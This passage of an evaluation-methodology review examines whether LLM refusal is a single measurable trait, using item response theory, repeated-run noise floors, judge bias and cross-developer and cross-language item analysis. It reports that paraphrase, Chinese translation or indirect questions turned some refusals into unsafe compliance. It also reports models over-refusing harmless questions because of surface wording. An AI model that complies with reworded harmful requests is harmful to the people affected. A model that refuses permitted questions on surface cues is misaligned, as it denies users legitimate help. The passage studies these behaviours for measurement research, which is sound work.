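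That result counts against reading refusal rates as a measure of good judgement. It doesn't show that refusals follow wording, though, because a general readiness to refuse is close to what the one-trait view proposes. The personality results are ambiguous in the same way. The models' response styles were fairly stable across similar tests, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions at all.

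Other questionnaire studies suggest that rewording may matter less than the format of the answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The answers were moderately consistent when the researchers rephrased the items, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. The scores also did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks such as writing reference letters.

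### Scores and rankings

Wording can change scores without changing which models score highest. In a test of cultural values, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in framing shifted models' scores by more than 20% of the scale but largely preserved the order of the 20 models. If refusal works the same way, wording is a source of difficulty that IRT can accommodate, and refusal can still be measured as a trait.

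For harmful requests, there is some evidence that models keep a similar ranking when the prompts change. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful prompts from records of real incidents and compared how models ranked on these prompts and on seven existing refusal tests. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of models kept the same order. If scores depended only on each benchmark's phrasing, the rankings would not agree this well unless the new prompts happened to contain similar cues.

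Responses to harmless requests may be less stable. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that two open-weight GPT models did well on most over-refusal tests but notably badly on OR-Bench. This reversal is expected if refusals follow wording, but it could also occur because OR-Bench's prompts are closer to real harm than those of the other tests.

### When wording is evidence of intent

Sensitivity to wording is a mistake only when the wording carries no information about what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues found 57 supposedly harmless prompts in which refusal depended on a phrase such as "what steps" or "without getting caught". Deleting the phrase lowered refusal rates by 4 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers treat the deletion as a change to the request, which makes sense for "without getting caught" because that phrase suggests the user wants to hide something.

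Suppose that 1% of the people who ask a certain question intend harm, and that 20% of them add "without getting caught", compared with 1% of the others who ask. With these invented figures, about 17% of the people who add the phrase intend harm. A model with a fixed threshold for refusing could reasonably answer the plain question and decline the longer one, and both responses would reflect the same underlying tendency.

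Röttger and colleagues also point out that a developer might accept some refusals of harmless questions about fictional violence, because a model that answers anything set "in a video game" is easy to misuse. An outside observer may be unable to distinguish such a policy from a crude reaction to violent words.

This defence doesn't cover a can of coke, or synonyms that keep the meaning the same. It is also weaker for cues that are easy to imitate. The engineering version of the firework question may have suggested expertise, but anyone who learns that technical language gets an answer can use it. The problem also affects large, recent models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording harmful requests while keeping their intent turned some refusals by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 into answers.

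## Testing refusal with alternative wordings

Survey researchers used split-ballot experiments to measure the effect of wording long before chatbots existed. *Forbid Or Allow?*, Frankovic's column for CBS News, describes the classic case, which Donald Rugg published in 1941. Rugg asked half of his respondents whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first half, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them. Because the questions were assigned at random, the two halves should have held similar opinions, so the 21-point gap came from the verb.

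*Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 1984) archives the data from more than 200 such experiments in 34 surveys. Later work showed that the effect of a word depends on the question. In a 1989 American survey that Frankovic cites, 32% said the law should not allow marriages between black and white people, but 19% said it should forbid them. For a similar pair of questions about a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 35% and 34%.

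Respondents can have a settled attitude despite such a gap. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) ran two experiments, on attitudes to environmental issues and to ethnic groups, and concluded that forbid and allow questions measure the same attitude, which people express differently on the answer scale. People may need stronger grounds to endorse a ban than to withhold permission, an explanation that *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* takes from later work by Chessa and Holleman. In IRT terms, the two questions measure one trait but differ in difficulty, and the same may be true of two wordings of a harmful request.

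### Split ballots with language models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey experiments on nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions, 40 of them forbid/allow pairs, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. Some pairs differed in ways known to change people's answers, while others differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't affect how people answer.

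No model shifted its answers as people do on all five of the biases tested, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of the typing errors. Models trained on human feedback reacted less than their base versions to the changes that affect people, but more to the typing errors. Where both versions changed significantly in response to errors, the effect was on average 81% larger in the feedback-trained version. We therefore can't use survey research to predict which rewordings will matter to a language model.

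Some of the pairs were poor equivalents. In one forbid/allow pair, the first version asks whether voting is a privilege that can have limits and the second asks whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid, so much more than the verb changes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used a more controlled design to study the tendency to agree. It worded each question in five ways, including a neutral choice between two options and a double negative in which "no" signals agreement. With these versions, a model that favours the word "yes" would give a different pattern of answers from one that favours agreement.

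### One model, every wording

Rugg could not have asked the same people both questions. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, explains why this rarely works. Respondents who remember their first answer tend to stay consistent with it. They may also assume that nobody asks the same thing twice, and look for an unintended difference in meaning. One study suggested that a gap of 20 minutes is enough for people to forget, but Krosnick doubts that this holds for every question, since people will remember being asked whether they ever ran over a cat or dog.

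He therefore prefers to give each person one version, although he then learns only about groups. If equal numbers of people switch from yes to no and from no to yes, the totals stay the same and the experiment shows no effect.

A researcher can give a language model each wording in a new conversation, so nothing carries over from earlier ones. The same model can then answer every version of every request, and the researcher can pair the answers by request. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 requests in one wording and 20 in another. A split-ballot comparison would find no difference, but paired answers would show whether the model refused the same 20 requests both times.

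One difficulty with pairing is that a model may answer differently even when the wording has not changed. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) addressed this before testing whether an earlier request affects a later one. The researchers gave six models 7,664 prompts once each. They then collected four more responses to every refused prompt outside the harmful set, each in a new conversation, which added 18,072 conversations.

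### The noise floor

Repeating each wording makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p₁ in one wording and p₂ in another. A response to the first wording and a response to the second disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two responses to the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the refusal probability for that wording. Averaged over the two wordings, this chance disagreement is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting it from the disagreement between wordings leaves (p₁ − p₂)², the squared difference in refusal probability.

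If a model refuses one wording with probability p₁ = 0.9 and another with probability p₂ = 0.6, the two wordings give different results 42% of the time. But repeating the same wording gives different results 33% of the time on average, so only 9 percentage points of the disagreement come from the rewording. A study that collected only one response per wording would make the effect look more than four times as large.

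*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how large this noise can be. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

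Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of its responses that carry the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N.

One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index was 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. He also reports the flip rate, the share of requests that received more than one label.

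| Model | Average index | Flip rate, all 20 settings | Flip rate, five runs at temperature 0 | Flip rate, five runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The flip rates of 18% to 28% and the index describe the same responses, although the flip rates sound more alarming. On the index, about 95% of responses to a typical request agreed with the majority. A flip rate grows with the number of runs because one exception is enough to count a request as flipped. If a model departs from its usual label 2% of the time, about 10% of requests will flip in five runs and 33% in twenty. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

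A weakness of the index is that it ignores which labels are involved. Eighteen refusals out of twenty responses give 0.9 whether the other two are partial answers or full instructions. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, and to 17.8% when he merged them with full compliance. Much of the instability therefore comes from switches between refusals and partial answers.

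This kind of instability is compatible with refusal being a trait. When a model's refusal level equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of refusing, so two runs will disagree half the time. Requests whose difficulty is far from the model's level should get nearly the same response on every run. Larsen's results fit this pattern. The models refused most requests, and requests with higher compliance rates were less stable (rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70) because they were closer to the halfway point. Requests with obviously alarming words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others.

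The number of runs a benchmark needs depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly too high, because the single response is one of the five votes.

In a simulation that Zhang and colleagues ran for the ten-language study, the first component's share of the variance rose from 24% with one response per prompt to 73% with ten. Averaging over repeated runs also explains this rise. If one response has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the benefit of a longer test, gives the reliability of an average of k responses as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If we treat the 24% as a reliability, the formula predicts 76% for ten responses, close to the simulated 73%.

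### Errors by the judge

Some of the flips come from the judge, not from the model under test. Larsen looked at requests to which a model gave exactly the same response five times at temperature 0. His judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still labelled the identical responses inconsistently for 9 of 154 such requests with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1. He had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

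A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled (kappa 0.62). They disagreed most often over responses that Llama called refusals and Claude called partial answers. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This drop does not measure judge error alone, because the responses that judges disagree on are also the model's borderline ones.

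Random errors by a judge raise the noise floor, so repeated runs will reveal them. Systematic errors are harder to detect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, took responses to safety-related prompts and added an apologetic refusal to the start of each, leaving the rest unchanged. They asked 11 judge models which version was safer, and the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, with a net advantage of 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o preferred it by 83 points. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and only Command R Plus was close to neutral.

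The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. An added apology changed the win rate by up to 15 points, which is still enough to make a polite model look safer than a blunt one. High agreement with human labels, as measured by kappa, didn't guarantee that a judge would resist the apology. Panels of several judges did better but were still affected by it. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a similar weakness in classifiers built to detect harmful responses, and linked it to training data in which refusals were almost always labelled harmless.

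Training can make a small judge model fairly accurate. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected more than 7,000 human labels and found that small judges trained on such labels could match GPT-4o's accuracy. But accuracy may vary with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judge models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence.

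The worst judge errors in a wording experiment are those that depend on the wording. If one version of a request draws more apologies, or responses in a language that the judge classifies less accurately, the judge's errors can make the model's refusal rate appear to differ between wordings when it does not. Repeating each prompt would not expose this, because the judge would make the same errors every time.

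### Five wordings of 370 harmful requests

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined paired wordings with a noise floor and a check on the judge. It used 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. Each request had five versions: the canonical wording, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The researchers prepared every version in advance, so all the models received the same text.

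Five models answered each version once at temperature 0, with responses limited to 256 tokens (word fragments). Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response refused and, separately, whether it gave usable help. It also judged whether each rewording kept the original intent. The table averages the published rates over the five models.

| Wording | Refused | Unsafe compliance | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
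| Canonical | 81.7% | 12.4% | |
| English paraphrase | 80.9% | 11.1% | 91.9% |
| Chinese translation | 75.2% | 12.5% | 93.8% |
| Mixed Chinese and English | 79.5% | 10.5% | 94.1% |
| Indirect question | 78.2% | 7.9% | 82.4% |

The average rates barely change across wordings. Indirect questions reduced unsafe compliance the most, but they also lost the original intent most often. No rewording consistently produced more unsafe compliance than the canonical wording. Results from political questionnaires are similarly stable on average. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models' average answers to the official and paraphrased versions of 62 items correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, though a single model's estimated position could still change substantially.

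To test individual changes, Zhou and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the requests that gave the same result in both wordings and asks whether the others changed equally often in each direction. In Chinese, 24 requests that had been safe with GPT-4o mini became unsafe, and 2 that had been unsafe became safe. The unsafe total rose from 28 to 50 of 370, or by 5.9 percentage points. If translation had no overall effect, each of the 26 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 26 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 is

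2 × (1 + 26 + 325) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.00001,

where 1, 26 and 325 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two changes in the rarer direction. The researchers ran 20 such tests, one for each model and rewording, and corrected for the number. This result easily survived the correction.

A split-ballot analysis would have missed this effect of wording. If 28 of 370 requests in one group and 50 of 370 in a separate group were unsafe, the p-value would be about 0.008, or about 0.17 after correction for 20 tests. Pairing removes the large differences between requests, which are irrelevant to the effect.

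This was the only significant increase. Five of the other tests found significant decreases in unsafe compliance, and fourteen found no significant change. Those fourteen are weak evidence of no effect, because the typical test had only 26 changed requests, enough to reliably detect a split only if about 78% of the changes went the same way.

### Stable averages and unstable requests

The total can stay the same even when responses to individual requests change. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe responses to 15.1% of requests in each of the canonical, Chinese and mixed versions. Yet 20 requests that received safe responses in the canonical wording received unsafe ones in at least one of the other versions. The last column of the table reports the same kind of change for 250 harmless questions from XSTest, reworded by the same process.

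| Model | Unsafe in canonical wording | Unsafe in at least one of five | Newly unsafe | Harmless questions newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18% |

A model has more chances to fail in five attempts than in one, even if the wording stays the same. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the canonical wording five times with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Neither model gave a new unsafe response to any of the 370 requests, so the true rate from repetition alone is probably below 1%. The 9.2% and 6.2% in the table are well above that. The researchers did not run this check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate of new unsafe responses.

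The claim in the paper's title, that canonical prompts underestimate the problem, is true only of the worst case. On average, the canonical wording led to unsafe compliance more often than three of the four rewordings did. Counting a request as unsafe if any version fails makes sense for someone worried about determined users, who can keep rephrasing. Estimating a model's refusal level requires the average over wordings, and for that purpose the canonical wording did fairly well across these five models.

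Refusals were less consistent than the unsafe rates suggest. The GPT models refused some versions but not others for 15% to 18% of requests. The figure was 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published noise floor covers changes in unsafe compliance but not in refusal, so some of this inconsistency may be due to chance.

Refusals and harm also sometimes fell together. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, and its unsafe compliance fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. A third of its Chinese responses neither refused nor gave usable help. The 256-token limit may be one reason, since it can cut off a response before anything usable appears. The Chinese version would therefore look less safe on a benchmark that scored only refusals and safer on one that scored only harm.

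The new unsafe responses are few and each depends on one label, so errors by the judge matter. GPT-4o relabelled 250 responses and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of the unsafe-compliance labels, but most responses were plainly safe and so easy to agree on. One judge marked 21 as unsafe and the other 19, and the published agreement implies that only 14 were marked unsafe by both. If GPT-4o were right in every disagreement, 2% to 3% of all responses would be false alarms by Claude. With four rewordings per request, false alarms at that rate could produce apparent new unsafe responses for 8% to 11% of requests.

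That is a worst case, and a human check makes it unlikely. An annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing Claude's labels. The two sets of labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance), and nearly as closely for Chinese and mixed-language responses as for English ones. Some of the new unsafe responses may still be judge errors, but probably not most of them.

Rewording can also lead models to refuse harmless questions, so it does more than weaken safety training. Of the harmless questions that models answered in the canonical wording, they refused between 6% and 18% in another wording. Anonto and colleagues found a similar effect with paraphrases of harmless requests. We would expect this if rewording moves requests across a threshold in both directions. The comparison between the harmful and harmless sets is loose, because they cover different topics and the researchers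 did not measure a noise floor for the harmless set.

### What the rewordings can and cannot test

Three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation software, and two contain Chinese. The range of 5% to 13% therefore mixes the effects of wording and language, and language is better treated as a difference between groups. Only the English paraphrase and the indirect question keep the language fixed. For the three models with published figures, the indirect question alone made between 1.1% and 4.6% of requests newly unsafe.

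Rewordings that changed a request's intent are a smaller concern. When the researchers excluded them, the share of requests that were unsafe in at least one version fell only from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not fall for GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. However, Claude also judged whether the intent had changed, so those judgements are not independent of the safety labels.

On average, one of the five wordings revealed 53% of the requests that were unsafe in at least one version, and three revealed 85%. These figures apply only to these five wordings. Researchers can't draw a random sample of wordings because there is no list of all the ways to phrase a request, so nobody can say how many more unsafe requests additional wordings would reveal. SORRY-Bench uses a wider range, rewording each of 440 harmful requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion, encryption and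 other languages. Xie and colleagues found that models' compliance varied significantly among them. But not all of these changes leave the request the same, because persuasion gives the model new reasons to comply and encryption also tests whether it can decode the request.

The indirect questions affected models differently, which may be the most important result for whether refusal is a trait. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe compliance fell from 18.9% to 6.8%, a significant decrease, while GPT-4o mini's rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.4%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate of the five models with the canonical wording and the second lowest with indirect questions. If the rewording had changed difficulty equally for every model, their order would have changed only by chance. However, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the indirect questions, so its response to them may be unusual. Repeating the test with rewordings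 by a different author would settle whether it is.

### Why the two noise floors differ

With the temperature set to 0, Larsen found that labels changed on 5% to 12% of requests, while Zhou and colleagues found no change in safety labels. Variation in the models' text doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but its labels never changed. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73% of requests, yet 5.1% of its labels flipped.

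Scoring probably explains much of the difference. Larsen counted any change among three labels, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted only changes between safe and unsafe. A shift from a refusal to a vague partial answer would be a flip in Larsen's study but could easily be no change in the other. Zhou and colleagues also ran their judge at temperature 0. If Larsen's judge made random errors at the same rate across all of Qwen 2.5's requests as it did on the identical responses, those errors would account for about 51 of that model's 81 flips. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives only one or two flips out of 45, so judge noise can't fully explain the difference.

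The requests also differed. Larsen's set included 112 about copyright, a category that Zhou and colleagues did not have. Of these, 89% were unstable over the 20 settings, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. A model asked for a song lyric may recite a few lines, describe the song or decline, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether the first two are refusals. Larsen also tested only small open-weight models, while the zero floor comes from GPT-4o mini and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. No study has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

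A noise floor therefore depends on the models, requests, labels and judge, so researchers can't reuse one from another study. It also depends on temperature. Zhou and colleagues could rely on a single response per wording because their floor was close to zero. At temperature 1, labels changed on 13% to 24% of requests for Larsen's four models across five runs of the same wording. That is at least as often as rewording made requests unsafe in the five-wording study. To detect the effect of wording under those conditions, researchers would have to collect many responses to each version and compare the refusal probabilities.

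## Testing whether items work alike across developers and languages

Rewording a request can affect some models more than others, as it did DeepSeek-V3 in the five-wording experiment. Models can also respond differently to an item with fixed wording. If a developer's training data included many requests similar to a benchmark item, its models may refuse that item more readily than other models that are equally strict overall.

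Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) look for such differences one item at a time. DIF should be rare if a refusal benchmark measures a single trait well, and common if each developer's models have learned their own surface cues.

### Matching models and comparing groups

In a DIF test, the analyst first estimates each model's refusal level, θ, from the whole benchmark. The analyst then sorts the models into bands with similar θ and compares how often models from two groups in the same band refuse a particular item. Without this matching, a strict developer's models would seem to show DIF on almost every item because they refuse more overall.

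Suppose developers A and B each have 30 models, which fall evenly into three bands. The table shows how many refuse one request.

| Band | A's models refusing | B's models refusing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low θ | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2.7 |
| Middle θ | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3.5 |
| High θ | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3.9 |

In the low band, the odds of refusal are 4 to 6 for A's models and 2 to 8 for B's, so A's odds are 2.7 times as high. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into a common odds ratio. If r is the number of a developer's models that refuse, s the number that don't, and n the number of models in the band, the ratio is

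Σ(r_A · s_B / n) / Σ(s_A · r_B / n) = (1.6 + 2.1 + 1.35) / (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.35) ≈ 3.3.

A difference that large could still be due to chance. If the developer made no difference, we would expect half the refusals in each band to come from A's models, or 3 + 5.5 + 8 = 16.5 in all. The actual number is 20. The test statistic is

χ² = (|20 − 16.5| − 0.5)² / 3.25 ≈ 2.8,

where 3.25 is the variance of the total and 0.5 is a correction for using whole numbers. The 5% significance level requires 3.84, so the test does not flag the item. With twice as many models and the same percentages, the statistic would be 6.7.

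In this example, A's models have higher odds of refusal in every band, by a fairly similar factor. Psychologists call this uniform DIF. In the two-parameter model, the item has a different difficulty for each group but the same discrimination. In non-uniform DIF, the discrimination differs too. Suppose A's models refuse 2, 5 and 8 times out of 10 in the three bands, while B's refuse 5 times out of 10 in each. The item then separates strict models from lenient ones among A's models but not among B's. The common odds ratio is exactly 1, so the Mantel–Haenszel test would not detect this DIF.

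Logistic regression can detect both kinds. The analyst fits

log-odds of refusal = c₀ + c₁θ + c₂G + c₃θG,

where G is 0 for A's models and 1 for B's. A non-zero c₂ alone indicates uniform DIF, and a non-zero c₃ indicates non-uniform DIF.

### Choosing anchor items

Matching models on θ is circular, because θ is estimated from the same items that the analyst wants to test. The IRT model can't solve this alone, because the probability of refusal depends on the gap between θ and the difficulty b. Adding 0.5 to every θ and every b in one group leaves all the predictions unchanged. To put two groups on one scale, researchers need anchor items, which they assume work alike in both.

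The choice of anchors can determine which items seem to have DIF. Suppose separate analyses give three items difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for A's models and −0.6, 0.4 and 2.4 for B's. If the first two items are the anchors, B's scale is offset by 0.4, and after correcting for that, the third item is 1.0 harder for B's models than for A's. If the third item is the anchor, the offset is 1.4, and the first two items are each 1.0 easier for B's models. Both interpretations fit the responses equally well.

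Analysts often estimate θ from all the items, remove those with the most DIF, re-estimate θ from the rest and repeat. This procedure, called purification, tends to work when most items are sound or when their biases roughly cancel out. It can fail when many items favour the same group, because the analyst may keep the biased items and remove the sound ones.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench

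Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF in the same HarmBench responses they had used to count traits. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, the only developers with at least eight models in the data. The two groups had similar average pass rates, 87% and 89%.

The researchers sorted the models into three bands and calculated a common odds ratio for each of the 398 items. Testing that many items at the 5% level would flag about 20 by chance, so they simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no differential item functioning (DIF) and recorded the largest odds ratio, in either direction, in each set. They flagged an item only if its ratio was larger than 95% of these maxima.

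The researchers flagged 13 items when they matched models on one overall refusal level, but only one when they matched models separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests. A logistic regression showed a similar drop, from 17 flagged items to 2. The table also includes a looser rule, which compares each item only with its own simulated values.

| Basis for matching | Items | Flags, strict rule | Flags, looser rule | Chance flags expected, looser rule |
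|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall level | 398 | 13 | 94 | 20 |
| Direct requests | 199 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| Scenario requests | 99 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright requests | 100 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Under the looser rule, separate matching cut the flags from 94 to 50, which is still two and a half times the number expected by chance. It seems to have removed the largest differences between the developers' models but not all the smaller ones.

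One possible reason for the drop is that the score mixes different kinds of request. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of direct and copyright requests. A's models pass 90% of the direct requests and 50% of the copyright ones, while B's pass 70% of each. All of them score 70% overall, so they fall into the same band. A typical direct request will then seem to favour A, with an odds ratio of 3.9, and a typical copyright request will seem to favour B. These differences can disappear if the analyst matches models on each kind of request separately, because they come from the combined score and not from any individual request.

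Separate matching can also hide real differences between developers. Suppose Anthropic's models were stricter than OpenAI's by the same amount on every scenario request. Anthropic's models would then have a higher estimated level for these requests, so the test would compare them with OpenAI's strictest models and find no DIF. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't treat the lack of flags as proof that the developers' models behave alike.

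These explanations overlap, because a mixed score produces flags between developers only if their models have different profiles, such as A's strength on direct requests. So the companies' models may really differ even though the flags dropped from 13 to 1, as long as they differ more on whole kinds of request than on individual items. On that reading, the HarmBench result supports reporting separate scores, but is little evidence that each company's models react to their own trigger phrases.

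Cybercrime may be an exception. When the researchers matched models on seven topics of harm, cybercrime still had two flagged items out of 67, or four by logistic regression. Two models that are equally strict about cybercrime may still disagree on particular requests because their developers draw the line in different places.

The researchers also compared closed models with open-weight ones. The strict rule flagged no items, even though the closed models passed far more of them. Items can therefore work alike even when average scores differ greatly. But neither of their tests could reliably detect non-uniform DIF, since the logistic regression did not include the θG term.

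### The same requests in ten languages

The same question applies to whether translated items work alike across languages. The same models can answer in every language, which makes matching easier. But a model may really be less strict in Swahili than in English, and the analyst has to distinguish that from the effect of a prompt becoming harder in translation.

The ten-language study by Zhang and colleagues used an extended two-parameter model to do this. The probability of a safe response is

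P = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where α is the prompt's discrimination. The other terms are as follows.

| Term | Specific to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | Refusal level in English |
| δ | Model and language | Change in the model's refusal level in that language |
| β | Prompt | Difficulty in English |
| γ | Language | Extra difficulty shared by all prompts in that language |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of one prompt in that language, which is its DIF |

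For English, δ, γ and τ are zero. If a prompt has α = 2 and β = 0, and a model has θ = 1, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2) = 0.88. If the model is slightly less strict in another language (δ = −0.2) and all prompts are slightly harder (γ = 0.3), the chance falls to σ(1) = 0.73. If this prompt also has a τ of 0.5 in that language, the chance falls to σ(0) = 0.50.

The responses alone don't determine these terms. If every prompt is 0.3 harder in Swahili, γ could be 0.3, every τ could be 0.3, or every model's δ could be −0.3. To choose between such solutions, Zhang and colleagues gave τ a prior distribution that pulls most values towards zero but allows a few large ones, and they selected 40 of the 315 prompts as anchors.

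To find the anchors, the researchers first discarded prompts that almost always or almost never received safe responses. They then compared each remaining prompt's difficulty and discrimination in English with those in every other language, and kept the 40 that differed least on average. The usual purification procedure had left no anchors, because few prompts work alike in ten languages. They therefore allowed the anchors' τ to differ slightly from zero.

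The researchers tested this method on simulated responses, where they knew which prompts had DIF. When half the prompts had DIF, equally often in each direction, only 4% of the chosen anchors had it. When DIF made all of those prompts harder, 60% of the anchors had it, which is worse than picking at random. With a mixture of DIF resembling the study's own estimates, the figure was 27%. The researchers acknowledge that this last result is only a consistency check, because the estimates already depend on the anchors.

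The anchors also showed non-uniform DIF in a separate logistic regression test, on average in three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. The extended model can't represent this kind of DIF because it gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language.

Despite these weaknesses, adding τ to the IRT model improved its predictions of hidden responses, raising the AUC from 0.888 to 0.940. It is less certain which prompts have the largest gaps. When the researchers replaced English with another language as the reference, only about 55 of the 100 largest gaps stayed on the list, on average.

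### Which prompts and models change

Zhang and colleagues counted a prompt as harder in a language if its τ was greater than the size of the shared shift, γ. By this measure, 44% of the 275 non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in each of the other seven languages. These counts are based on estimates and include differences whether or not they were statistically significant. The largest gaps tended to be on prompts about physical harms such as theft and weapons.

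Bad translation explains little of the overall variation in τ. Automatic ratings of translation quality correlated with τ at about −0.10, which corresponds to 1% of the variance. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated only 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, too few to account for most of the gaps. Poor translations did have larger gaps, with an average τ of 0.58 compared with 0.13 for good translations. One of the worst translations changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car".

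Some accurate translations also had large gaps. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. A request that keeps its literal meaning in translation can still seem less threatening or less specific to a reader in another country.

The judge may have contributed too. Two people checked 30 of GPT-5.2's labels in each language. Their average agreement with those labels was nearly perfect for English (a kappa of 0.96) but only 0.73 for Chinese and Bengali. Judges also disagreed about safety more often on the 100 prompts with the largest gaps (17.7%) than on the rest (9.8%). Across all the prompts, though, disagreement was only very weakly related to the size of τ.

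The models' refusal levels also changed with language. Of the 61 model configurations, 22 gave their highest share of unsafe responses in English, although researchers have usually found safety training to be weakest in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok's responses were unsafe for 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Correcting for responses that showed the model had not understood the prompt changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

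When only one setting per model was counted, six of 16 models were least safe in English. On the XSafety dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but they included eight more from OpenAI and eight fewer from xAI. The pattern therefore appears with more than one set of prompts, but which models show it depends on the prompts.

A model's language profile seems to be a property of the model. Two settings of the same model differed in δ by 0.051 on average, while different models with similar overall rates of unsafe responses differed by 0.377. So a single refusal level is not enough to compare models across languages, even if each model's level is stable within a language.

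Translation affects the difficulty of ordinary test questions as well. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated maths and general-knowledge questions to about 100 small open-weight models. After using anchors to adjust for overall differences between languages, they found that 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the general-knowledge items were significantly easier or harder than in English. Because DIF across languages is common even on questions that don't involve refusal, it is weak evidence that refusals follow surface cues.

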